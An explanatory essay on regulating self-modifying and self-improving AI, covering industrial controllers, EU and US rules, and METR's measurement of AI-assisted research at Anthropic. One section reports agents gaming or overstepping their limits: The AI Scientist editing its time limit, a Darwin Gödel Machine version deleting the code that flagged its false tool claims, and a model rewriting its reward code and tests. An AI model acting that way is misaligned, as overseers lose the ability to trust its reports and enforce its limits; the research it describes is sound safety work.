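A single machine can be hard to supervise too, because people come to trust it. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) discusses the death of a Tesla driver in Florida in 2016. The car hit a lorry crossing the road while using Autopilot, which steers and brakes but requires the driver to pay attention. American investigators found that the design had allowed the driver to rely on it too much and disengage for long periods. Dobbe applies the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's argument that operators' errors are a product of their working environment. Telling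 supervisors to concentrate harder will therefore achieve little if they have nothing to do for hours.

Automatic systems are better suited to emergencies that develop in seconds, while people are more useful for decisions that can wait a few minutes, such as whether to open a road, let a vehicle in or restart a truck. A rule on human supervision should specify which decisions need a person, limit the number of machines per supervisor and require each machine to stop if nobody responds.

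In 2025 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues argued in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that the risks to people grow as they give up more control to an AI system. They mainly object to agents that can write and run their own code beyond limits that people set in advance. Accidents with haul trucks seem to have fallen even though people have given up all the driving, which appears to conflict with the general claim, but a truck that fully controls its own steering cannot extend that control to anything else. The argument is much stronger for general systems, whose supervisors would have the same limited attention and far more to watch.

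### General models inside industrial robots

Robots are becoming more general. In March 2025 Google DeepMind introduced Gemini Robotics, a version of its general-purpose Gemini model that turns camera images and ordinary language into robot movements, known as a vision-language-action model. In January 2026 the robot maker Boston Dynamics announced a partnership with Google DeepMind to use such models in Atlas, its humanoid robot for factories. These models are attractive because a worker could tell a robot to sort a new kind of part, while an older robot cell would need an engineer to program it.

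A factory could put such a model in the robot cell and allow it only to move castings. The fence, the speed limit and the stop circuit would protect workers from the arm just as well as before. A fence would not protect workers from a humanoid that walks around the factory, but engineers could still limit its speed and force.

The other safety claims would no longer hold. The model would not be knowledge-limited, because its general training covers far more than castings. It would also not be limited to sensor data, because it accepts language and might treat words printed on a crate as an instruction. The safety case would then depend almost entirely on the controls around the model. Lee, Zhu and colleagues add that outside suppliers maintain many large models and may update them without the user's control, so the model in the robot may not be the one the factory tested.

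Mistakes in those controls would also matter more with a general model. If a technician accidentally connects a narrow truck controller to the company's network, the controller cannot use the connection, but a general model that can write software might be able to. Narrow training would still limit what a model could do if the permissions restricting it failed.

A factory can get some of the benefit without this risk. Engineers can use a general model outside the cell to draft a program for each new part, check the program in simulation and load it into a conventional robot controller. This is slower than giving a robot spoken orders, and someone has to check each program. If a factory runs the general model in the robot itself, a regulator should class the robot as a general system, even if its task is routine.

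## Keeping a deployed system from changing itself

A safety test is evidence about the version tested. Suppose a mine runs 50 identical driverless trucks for 20 hours a day each, or 1,000 truck-hours a day. After 30 days without a serious failure, the mine can be 95% confident that the true rate of such failures is below about one in 10,000 hours (by a standard rule of thumb, three divided by the number of failure-free hours). If the trucks' software changed every night, each version would have only one day's record, and the mine could be that confident only of a rate below about one in 333 hours. Records from earlier versions would still be evidence, but only to the extent that each version resembled the last.

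A usable ban on self-modification has to separate dangerous changes from harmless ones. A truck scale that resets its zero each morning changes itself in a trivial sense, and preventing the reset would make nobody safer.

### From calibration to changing goals

The table runs roughly from mild to strong, according to how much of the system each kind of change can reach.

| Kind of change | What changes | Whether it lasts | How an inspector can detect it |
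|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | A few named numbers, such as a sensor's zero point | Until the next calibration | Compare the numbers with their permitted ranges |
| Adaptation within a prompt | The model's temporary working state | Until the session ends | Repeat a test at the start and end of a long session |
| Stored memory | Notes or records that the system reads later | Until someone deletes them | Read the files, then erase them and repeat the tests |
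| Online learning | The model's weights | Yes | Compare the weights' fingerprint with the approved one |
| Writing new tools | Programs the system can run | Yes, if it saves them | Compare the programs present with an approved list |
| Editing its own code | The software around the model, or the training procedure | Yes | Compare the code's fingerprint with the approved one |
| Changing goals or permissions | What the system aims at, or what it may touch | Yes | Compare instructions and access rights with a copy held elsewhere |

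A file's fingerprint, or hash, is a short number that a standard program calculates from the file. Changing even one weight gives a different hash, so an inspector needs only minutes to check whether a file of billions of weights has changed. The inspector must calculate the hash with separate equipment, because a system that can edit its own code could also edit the part that reports the hash.

Adaptation within a prompt is the hardest kind to detect because no file changes. Memory can also change a system more than it appears to. If an agent saves the note "the speed limit no longer applies" and obeys it the next day, it has changed its own permissions, even though its weights and code still match the approved version.

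Even a small change can have serious effects. A single wrong number in a brake's calibration can kill someone, while online learning in a film recommender may do little harm.

### Research systems that rewrite themselves

In 2025 Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced the Darwin Gödel Machine, a programming agent that edits its own code. The agent consists of a fixed language model and the software that lets it read files, make edits and run tests. At each step the system picks an agent from an archive and has it propose and program a change to itself. The system then tests the new version on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it still works. The agents' score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software faults to repair, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages. The changes included better editing tools and a step that tries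 several solutions before choosing one.

The Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its scores while its model's weights stayed the same, so an inspector who checked only the weights would have found no change. The result also bears on Benthall's argument that self-modification without new data brings little improvement, but the system did receive information from outside, because the tests showed which changes had worked.

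Self-Adapting Language Models (SEAL), which Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues also published in 2025, changes a model's weights. After reading a passage, the model writes its own study notes, and a training program fine-tunes the model on them. The model learns to write better notes because the researchers reward those that lead to better answers. It then answered 47% of questions about the passages correctly without seeing them again, compared with 33% before any of this training. However, as the model learned more passages one after another, it became worse at answering questions about the earlier ones. A deployed system that learned this way could lose a skill it had when inspectors approved it.

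### Self-modification that nobody designed

Researchers built both of these systems to change themselves, but a model can also acquire a way of learning that nobody programmed. In the 2019 paper *Risks from Learned Optimization*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued that training might produce a network that runs its own search for good actions, with an aim that differs from the one in training. They expected this to be more likely when the training tasks are varied, because a general search method then takes less space than a separate answer for each task.

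A simple case shows how a network with fixed weights can learn. Suppose a program must predict y from x using the rule y = w·x, and it starts with w = 0. One ordinary training step on the examples (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on gives

w = η · Σ yᵢxᵢ

where η is the size of the step. The prediction for a new x is therefore

η · Σ yᵢ(xᵢ · x)

In its simplest form, attention, the part of a language model that compares the current input with earlier ones, can calculate the same sum. It multiplies each earlier answer yᵢ by the similarity between xᵢ and x, and adds the results. With the examples 1 → 2 and 2 → 4 and a step of 0.2, w becomes 0.2 × (2 + 8) = 2, so the prediction for 3 is 6. The network has fitted a rule to two examples without changing any of its weights. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed in 2023 that small models trained on such problems behave very much as though they were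 taking such steps.

This learning disappears when the session ends, and it is often useful. For example, a truck controller might infer from the last minute of wheel slip that the road is icy. Because of such learning, "locked" cannot mean that a system always behaves the same way. But such learning is not evidence that a controller will start rewriting its files, which requires access to them.

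Agents that do have such access have sometimes altered their own limits. In 2024 Chris Lu and colleagues at the company Sakana AI described The AI Scientist, an agent that runs machine-learning experiments. When an experiment exceeded its time limit, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, researchers added markers to reveal when an agent falsely claimed to have used a tool, and one version got a perfect score by removing the code that recorded the markers.

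In a 2024 experiment, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often this happens. They trained a model on a series of tasks that it could cheat at, starting with flattery, and then gave it access to a copy of the code that calculated its reward. It rewrote that code in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of those it also altered the tests that would have exposed the change. The rate is low, but the researchers had not trained the model to tamper with its reward. Each system in these cases was pursuing a score or a finished task and could edit the file that contained its limit, so none of them needed a wish for self-improvement.

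### What a locked controller and an agent can reach

A locked truck controller turns sensor readings into steering, throttle and brake commands, and it has no command for writing to a disk. Even if training had somehow given it a reason to alter itself, it could drive badly but could not change its own software. Any change would have to come from outside, such as from a technician, an intruder or a faulty update program.

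By contrast, an agent that can run commands on its own computer could rewrite its instructions, save a program that starts whenever the computer does, or fine-tune a copy of its model if it has the weights and enough computing power. A developer can remove most of these options by giving the agent read-only access to its own files and keeping its permissions on a separate machine. This protection depends on the settings being correct, and an agent that writes software well may find a mistake in them.

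Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, discuss the objection that current AI systems are fairly simple mathematical objects that improve mainly through more data, which does not lead to self-improvement. They reply that a new method could change this suddenly, before anyone had safeguards ready. The objection is sound for the truck controller, which cannot modify itself whatever methods researchers discover, but the Darwin Gödel Machine shows that it is out of date for programming agents.

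### European rules on self-evolving machines

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), comes closer than any other law to regulating self-modification in mines and factories. It applies from 20 January 2027 and uses the term "self-evolving behaviour" without defining it.

Manufacturers must set the limits of a machine's safety functions in their risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change its settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. A self-evolving machine must not act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. The Austrian newspaper Heute gives an example in *Mähroboter*: a robot mower that learns while it works may not start mowing the pavement as well.

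The regulation also requires much of the information an inspector would need. A machine must identify the software it needs to operate safely and collect evidence of any change to its software, whether legitimate or not. The record of safety software versions must go back five years. A self-evolving machine must also keep data on its safety decisions for a year.

If machine learning with self-evolving behaviour performs a safety function, such as stopping a press when someone reaches in, the manufacturer also needs an assessment by an independent body. *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026), guidance from the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery, limits this assessment to the embedded learning system. That keeps the cost down, but the manufacturer remains responsible for finding problems in how the learning system and the rest of the machine work together.

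Companies disagree about which systems count as self-evolving. The certification company Intertek (2025) argues that a model counts if it learned its behaviour from data, even if its weights are fixed before sale. On that reading, a manufacturer that locked its safety camera's model would still need the independent assessment. A narrower reading fits some of the regulation's wording better. The regulation requires manufacturers to consider hazards from an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour over its lifecycle, and a locked model is not intended to evolve after sale. Intertek's reading has a sensible purpose, since a locked model can also fail on inputs nobody tested, but a ban on self-modification needs a term that covers only changes after installation.

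Manufacturers' associations asked to delay the independent assessments by at least 24 months, partly because of this uncertainty. Trade unions objected that the assessments were crucial to safety. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* reports that the associations dropped the request in early 2026 without giving a reason. The uncertainty remains because, by October, the officials and experts drafting the official guide had still not agreed on its chapter about AI safety functions, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*.

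The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) removed machinery from the direct scope of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from the French workplace-risk body EUROGIP, confirms that the change took effect on 27 July and did not change the Machinery Regulation's January 2027 start date.

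Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* calls the result a "two-year limbo". This is partly unfair, because the same amendment postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties for other products of this kind to the same date in 2028. The article's point about accident records is stronger. It gives the hypothetical example of a forklift whose automatic brake fails to recognise a person, leaving the driver no way to find out why. The Machinery Regulation will require a self-evolving system to keep the relevant data, but only so that the manufacturer can prove compliance when an authority asks, and the regulation gives the driver no right to see the data.

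### Medical devices and aircraft

American regulators of medical devices have dealt with learning software for longer. In 2019 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) distinguished "locked" algorithms, which always give the same result for the same input, from "adaptive" ones, which change with use. Under the usual procedure, a manufacturer that significantly changed an approved device had to apply again, which would be impractical for software that changes every month.

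The solution is a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA describes in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The manufacturer submits the plan with its original application. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will make and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the manufacturer can then make the covered changes without a new application for each, but some changes still require one.

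Suppose a program looks for tumours in scans from two brands of scanner. An approved plan might let its maker retrain it for a third brand if it still finds at least 95% of the tumours in a fixed set of test scans. The maker would have to apply to the regulator again to use the program to diagnose a different disease. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) considers such plans particularly useful for devices designed to evolve. The regulator approves the limits and the test in advance, so the software can improve without anyone having to guess how it will change.

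Aviation regulators are stricter about systems that keep learning in use. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers only systems that finish learning before they enter service. The Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* separates "learned" AI, which is fixed in use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, and treats learning AI as far harder to approve.

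The required level of safety helps explain this caution. Aircraft designers must usually show that a catastrophic failure is expected less than once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, so regulators rely heavily on evidence about how engineers designed and checked the system. If the system keeps learning in flight, much of that evidence no longer applies.

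### A crusher that retunes itself every night

A cone crusher breaks ore between two steel surfaces, and the gap between them largely determines the size of the crushed rock. The steel wears away, so the gap slowly widens. Suppose the gap should be 12 millimetres and grows by 0.1 millimetres a day. After 30 days without correction, it reaches 15 millimetres, and the rock comes out too coarse for the next machine.

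The mine therefore buys a controller that retunes itself at midnight. It compares the size of the day's rock with the target and adjusts three numbers: the allowance for wear, the estimated hardness of the ore, and how sharply it cuts the feed when the motor strains. Whether this retuning should count as forbidden self-modification depends on how the engineers built the controller.

In an acceptable version, each number has a fixed range, enforced by a separate device that the retuning program cannot alter. The engineers choose 11 values for each number and test all 1,331 (11³) combinations in simulation, then try the most extreme ones on the real crusher. Every setting the nightly retuning can produce has therefore been tested or lies between tested settings.

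The ranges must be fixed relative to the tested settings. Limiting each night's change is not enough, because a number that rises by 1% a night doubles in 70 nights.

Suppose the controller instead retrains all 200,000 weights of a neural network each night. Nobody could test the range of possible results, since even two values for each weight would give 2^200,000 combinations. The new network might also be worse, because, as Benthall points out, learning correctly from a biased sample can make predictions less accurate. After a week of soft ore, the network might fit soft ore perfectly and jam the crusher when hard rock arrives. This version fails, but the mine could still retrain a copy of the network on another computer, test it on old records of every type of ore, and have an engineer decide whether to install it.

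A third version changes only one number, the motor load at which the crusher shuts down. It also fails, because the shutdown protects people and equipment, and a controller rewarded for crushing more ore has an incentive to raise that limit.

European law would treat these versions somewhat differently. The Digital Omnibus excludes systems meant only to optimise performance from the AI Act's definition of a safety function, and the Machinery Regulation's definition covers only protective measures. The first two versions would therefore probably not need independent assessment, although neither may create a hazard. A ban on self-modification should still rule out the second, because nobody has tested the network it produces each night.

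The example suggests a rule that an inspector could apply to any narrow system:

1. A system may change a setting by itself only if the developer named the setting and its range before installation and tested the system across that range.
2. The system must have no way to change those ranges, its weights, its code, its goals, its permissions or its safety functions.
3. Temporary working state must clear at a stated interval, and the developer must test the system for at least that long. Stored records may not contain instructions that the system will follow.
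4. Equipment outside the system must record every change and be able to restore the tested settings.
5. Any other change creates a new version, which a named person must test and install.

Routine approval can undermine the fifth condition. If an engineer receives a new network every morning and approves it with one click, the crusher is in effect retraining itself. A monthly release with a written test report gives the engineer time to reject a bad network. The rule also does not cover a system that helps build its successor.

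### The cost of a fixed model

Locked models get worse as the world changes. Daniel Vela and colleagues tested this in 2022 with four common types of model and 32 datasets from health care, transport, finance and weather. In 91% of the combinations of model and dataset, the model became less accurate with age. Some declined gradually, while others worked well for a long time and then failed suddenly.

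A mine can plan for a gradual decline in a model's accuracy. Suppose a locked model misjudges the ore 4% of the time when new, the rate rises by half a percentage point a week, and the mine can tolerate 7%. The model will reach that limit in six weeks. If testing a replacement takes two weeks, engineers must start by the end of the fourth week. Each release takes staff time, and a mine with crushers in several pits may need a different model for each. If the models retrained themselves, the mine would avoid that work, but an inspector would soon have to examine several unfamiliar systems instead of a few approved ones.

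A schedule cannot deal with sudden changes, such as a new seam of clay. The system needs to detect when its inputs no longer resemble its training data and switch to a simple fallback, such as a slow feed and a fixed gap, until a person has dealt with the problem. The mine loses some production each time this happens.

The drawback of locking a model is more serious when the model protects people. A camera model that learned to recognise workers in summer may miss some of them in heavy snow. One that kept learning might improve after a few days, but it would be learning from its mistakes around real people, usually with nobody to correct it when it missed someone. It is safer to slow or stop the machines when snow begins, collect and label images of workers in winter clothing, and install a new version once it has passed its tests.

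## Deciding whether AI that helps build AI counts as self-improvement

A ban on self-modification keeps a semi-autonomous truck or crusher the same as the one people tested, but it hardly affects a laboratory that uses one AI system to build the next. People usually call that process recursive self-improvement, but they disagree about how much of the work machines must do before the term applies. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reserves it for a system that designs and develops its own successor without human involvement. The magazine Reason uses it for AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI, which could describe a laboratory where people still make the decisions. No laboratory is known to have met the first definition, but at least one is already doing something close to the second.

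### Improvement without self-modification

Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that AI could improve AI at an accelerating rate without any system modifying itself. AI research consists of separate tasks, such as devising training methods, writing tests, searching for better network designs and designing chips. None of these tasks needs a system that can do everything. If advances in AI can speed up any human task, they can speed up these too. Specialised tools could then shorten the whole research cycle, and the better AI it produces would go into the next set of tools.

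Suppose a laboratory takes 12 months to produce a new model: six to write the code, four to run experiments and two to test the result. A coding tool cuts the coding to three months, a program that makes better use of the chips cuts the experiments to three, and an automatic tester cuts the testing to one. The next model takes seven months, and engineers can use it to make a better coding tool, although none of the tools has changed its own weights, code or goals.

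Drexler thought building a self-modifying agent was the harder way to get the same result. Its developers would have to build every research skill into one system. They would also lose the advantages of ordinary development, in which engineers pool data from many copies of a product, build a new version centrally and test it before release. By 2017, researchers were already using narrow search programs to find better network designs and training algorithms, although people still had to define what the programs searched through.

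AlphaChip, which Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google described in 2021, is a later example. It places blocks of circuitry on a chip one at a time and learns from a score that rewards short wiring and penalises crowding. Google has used it on several generations of the chips that train its AI models. Other researchers dispute how far its layouts improve on those from experts and existing software, so its contribution may be small. But it is a narrow system that helps design the hardware for training later systems, possibly including later versions of AlphaChip.

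The rule for the crusher would not stop any of this. A laboratory could lock every model and have a named engineer test and install each new version. An inspector who compared the files' fingerprints would find nothing wrong, no matter how fast the models were improving.

Drexler found the argument reassuring because people can test separate, stable tools more easily than a single agent that keeps rewriting itself. That is a good answer to the first step of the danger, an agent with the wrong goal, but a much weaker one to the second, in which machines improve faster than people can respond. This is because Drexler expected basic research of this kind to run fast with little human intervention. He also conceded that there is "no bright line" between safe AI services and unsafe agents, and that the services would make such agents easier to build.

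### Measurements at Anthropic

The best measurement of this loop comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. It published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November, after working with Anthropic's data for 11 weeks. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's description of its evidence, which included training records, staff surveys, about 15 interviews and test scores for unreleased Anthropic models.

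METR compared how quickly Anthropic's models improved before and after October 2025, using Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's combined index of test results. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based on this and other evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though its researchers would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

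METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI and called that figure uncertain. If the pace has doubled and the 80% figure is right, then without AI's help Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace.

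People still direct the work. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training by itself, and Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly helped as an assistant. In informal polls, staff estimated that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. This is compatible with a doubling of productivity for the company as a whole. If AI does 55% of the work 12 times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, all the work together takes about half as long (0.45 + 0.55/12 ≈ 0.5).

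METR nevertheless treated the polls as very weak evidence, with good reason. In its own 2025 experiment, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved a lot since then, but people may be no better at judging their own speed. Counting code can also overstate the gain in productivity. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and said that this figure almost certainly overstated the gain.

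Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings that the index measures tasks whose answers are easy to check, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Either could exaggerate the acceleration. Progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI assistance. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. METR thinks causes other than AI assistance played a large part in late 2025.

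Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defending the decision. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speed-up could show others how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR's judgement. A regulator would need the same access as METR, since an earlier estimate that left out the newest unreleased models came to only 1.7.

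Benthall's case against an intelligence explosion depends on improvements getting harder to find as AI advances. METR saw no strong sign of this at Anthropic, and no shortage of data or computing power that would stop progress in the next 12 months. But METR's understanding of these limits changed several times during the assessment, and it is not confident in the conclusion. A year of data from one company is also not enough to tell whether the pace of progress has doubled once or keeps doubling.

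### Proposed rules against the loop

*A Narrow Path*, the campaign group ControlAI's 2024 plan for preventing superintelligence, would prohibit AIs from improving other AIs, which is one of the broadest rules proposed. In addition to this restriction on how AIs are used, the plan would require developers to show the limits of a system's capabilities in advance.

Representative Ro Khanna of California plans a bill with a narrower target. *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* (Stan, 2026) describes a summary of his Human Control Over AI Act, but not the bill's text. According to the summary, the bill would ban models that recursively improve themselves or change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. The ban would last until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity.

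Khanna has explained the main term in two ways. *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes him describing AI that can "improve itself and exceed human capability". Two weeks later, he described AI that people no longer train because it "can train itself", and said that nobody could build it yet (IANS, *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*).

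Representative Greg Casar of Texas posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) the day after METR's assessment came out. In an interview released on 11 November, he called for a "skinny bill" on that subject alone and thought it might attract Republican votes. Asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the broader Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which he and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in September. As Reason points out, that act never defines recursive self-improvement. Its closest provision bans systems with "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development.

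### Four test cases

Four systems show how differently these rules would work.

- A compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions for a chip. The compiler optimiser is a small trained model that chooses among ways of doing this, and it makes most programs, including those that train AI, run 3% faster.
- The chip-layout tool resembles AlphaChip.
- The coding assistant is a general-purpose model that writes code for AI researchers, who decide what to try and whether to keep the result.
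- The training agent chooses an idea, edits the training code, trains a model, keeps the change if the scores improve and starts again, with no person involved.

The table applies the rules' published wording to each. For Casar's proposal it uses the phrase from the act he pointed to.

| System | *A Narrow Path*: no AIs improving AIs | *A Narrow Path*: limits shown in advance | Khanna's bill | Casar's short bill |
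|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler optimiser | Forbidden for AI programs, if a faster AI counts as an improved one | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, since 3% is not a great acceleration |
| Chip-layout tool | Probably allowed, since a chip is not an AI | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear, since it automates one part of the work |
| Coding assistant | Forbidden for work on AI | Forbidden | Allowed | Probably forbidden for everyone |
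| Training agent | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden if it trains its own successor | Forbidden |

ControlAI's first condition covers most of the loop, but taken literally it would forbid some of the best methods for making AI safer or narrower. For example, O'Brien and colleagues' data filter relied partly on a trained program, and distillation uses one model to train another. The condition probably doesn't cover chips, although better chips speed up every stage of training.

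The second condition sorts the four systems better. An engineer can say in advance that a layout tool will only arrange circuits. Nobody can list everything a general coding assistant might do, and the training agent poses a greater problem because it produces a new model that nobody has examined. This condition would ban the assistant even for people who use it for accounts or websites, but the plain restriction would too.

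Khanna's bill applies only when people are no longer involved in the process, so the training agent is the only system it might cover. Its developer could argue that the agent trains a different model, not itself. The developer could also have an engineer approve each new experiment with one click, which would put a person back in the process without slowing it down. Khanna's later explanation might also cover a crusher controller that retrains its network every night, because it does train itself, even though nobody fears it. His earlier explanation would exclude the controller, because it also requires the AI to exceed human capability.

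Where Casar draws the line depends on which of his descriptions becomes law. In September he described recursive self-improvement as models building more advanced versions of themselves without human input, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. That description covers only the training agent. The act's wording is much broader. A lawyer could dispute whether METR's doubling is a "great" acceleration, but Reason notes that automating the research is enough by itself. Because the act covers systems based on what they can do, not how they are used, a hospital that bought the coding assistant to maintain its booking system would also break the law.

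### Judging a tool by what it helps to build

Based on METR's evidence, most of Anthropic's acceleration seems to come from researchers using AI as an assistant, so a ban that applies only when no people are involved would not slow the doubled pace. Such a ban is defensible if the aim is only to prevent a process that people cannot stop, but not if the aim is to give safety research and government time to keep up.

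A ban on greatly accelerating AI development could slow today's loop, but someone would have to measure the acceleration first. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 includes both a modest gain and an enormous one. A bipartisan bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have NIST, the American standards institute, track AI's part in building new AI, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. The bill would not slow development by itself, but any later limit on the pace would need such figures.

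The plain restriction reduces the problem because it already forbids general-purpose coding assistants and any training agent that runs on a general model, but it still allows narrow tools. A locked program that only searches for better network designs is narrow and never modifies itself, yet a company could use it to develop a forbidden general model.

It would be better to judge such a tool by what it helps to build. Under this rule, a developer could use AI to help develop another AI system only after showing that the new system would be narrow. Data filters and distillation would remain legal for making a truck controller, but searching for better general models would be an offence even before anyone trained one. Makers of compilers and chips cannot know what every customer will build, so for those products the limit has to apply to the company that trains the model.

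## Writing the boundary into law

A rule that lets people build only narrow AI systems needs a legal definition of "narrow". The European Union's AI Act comes closest to supplying one, by defining the opposite, a general-purpose model. American and British bills instead define superintelligence, a much more distant limit, and some of the abilities that their sponsors expect to appear first.

### The European definition of a general-purpose model

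Under the AI Act, a model is general-purpose if it "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", regardless of how its maker sells it. This definition depends on what the model can do, but the Act does not specify which tasks count, how many are required, or how well a model must perform them.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, use training compute as an indicator that a model is general-purpose. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a model meets the indicator if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The law firm Freshfields notes that the draft had set the figure at 10^22. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the Commission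 preferred a single number that developers can estimate to a list of tasks or abilities. This is practical because a developer can work out training compute before training starts, while a test of abilities needs a finished model.

The number is only an indication. Freshfields explains that a model above it is not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow job, and a model below it can be general-purpose if it does many things well. The guidelines' examples of large models that can count as narrow include those that transcribe speech, sharpen images, forecast the weather or play games.

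Two of the Commission's worked examples show why the exceptions are necessary. Engineers commonly estimate a language model's training compute as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes a model with 3.8 billion weights and 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

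and puts it below the line. Another model, with only a billion weights, used 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP because its developer trained it for much longer. The figures appear to be those of Microsoft's Phi-3-mini and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. Phi-3-mini is the more capable of the two, so an official who looked only at compute would call the weaker model general and the stronger one narrow.

The guidelines are not binding but will guide enforcement, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. A line that depends on a vague word like "significant" is tolerable here because crossing it mostly means more paperwork. Makers of the most powerful models must also notify the Commission and take steps to keep the models safe, but they may still sell them. If crossing the line meant a ban, companies would go to court over the meaning of "significant".

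A ban would also have to drop the exception in the Act's definition for models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Otherwise, a laboratory could build a general agent and run it on its own computers for months before the definition applied. The main changes in the 2026 Digital Omnibus do not concern this definition.

### Self-modification in S. 2938

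In 2025 US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Its duties apply to "advanced" systems, which Congress Docket, a site that summarises bills, describes as those trained with more than 10^26 operations. That is a thousand times the European figure. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it.

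Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would bar developers from deploying an advanced AI system before giving the Department of Energy detailed information about it, including its training data and weights. Violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day.

S. 2938 also defines superintelligence as AI that can work autonomously for long periods, outperform people at many kinds of mental work and modify itself. The bill would have the department assess whether AI could reach that point and give Congress options for preventing or managing it, which might include nationalisation, but it would not ban such systems. The developer of an agent that rewrites its own code would have no duties under the bill if the agent's model took less than 10^26 operations to train.

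In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the charity that Karnofsky criticised under its earlier name, welcomes the bill but points out that developers would not have to disclose anything before training a system or using it internally. This is a serious gap for anyone worried about self-improvement, because a laboratory would probably use a system that speeds up AI research in its own work long before selling it.

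### Two versions of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September as S. 5493. Its definition of superintelligence changed between those dates. Their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers AI that can "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and AI that someone could easily modify to do so. The press release for the introduced bill, which the Orlando Advocate reproduces in *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, instead describes AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". In both versions, a system also counts if it could disempower humanity.

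Suppose an AI system is better than people in 30 of 100 fields, equal to them in 60 and worse in 10. The first version would ban it because it matches or exceeds people across a broad range of fields, but the second would not, since it exceeds them in fewer than half.

The change matters less than it seems to, because the introduced bill has a separate and much wider ban. Reason quotes its definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, and a system with any one of them is illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy, even inside the company that made it. According to Reason and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the six include the capacity to

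- automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development,
- get around restrictions to hack into computers,
- give "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons,
- deceive humans, and
- modify its own functions.

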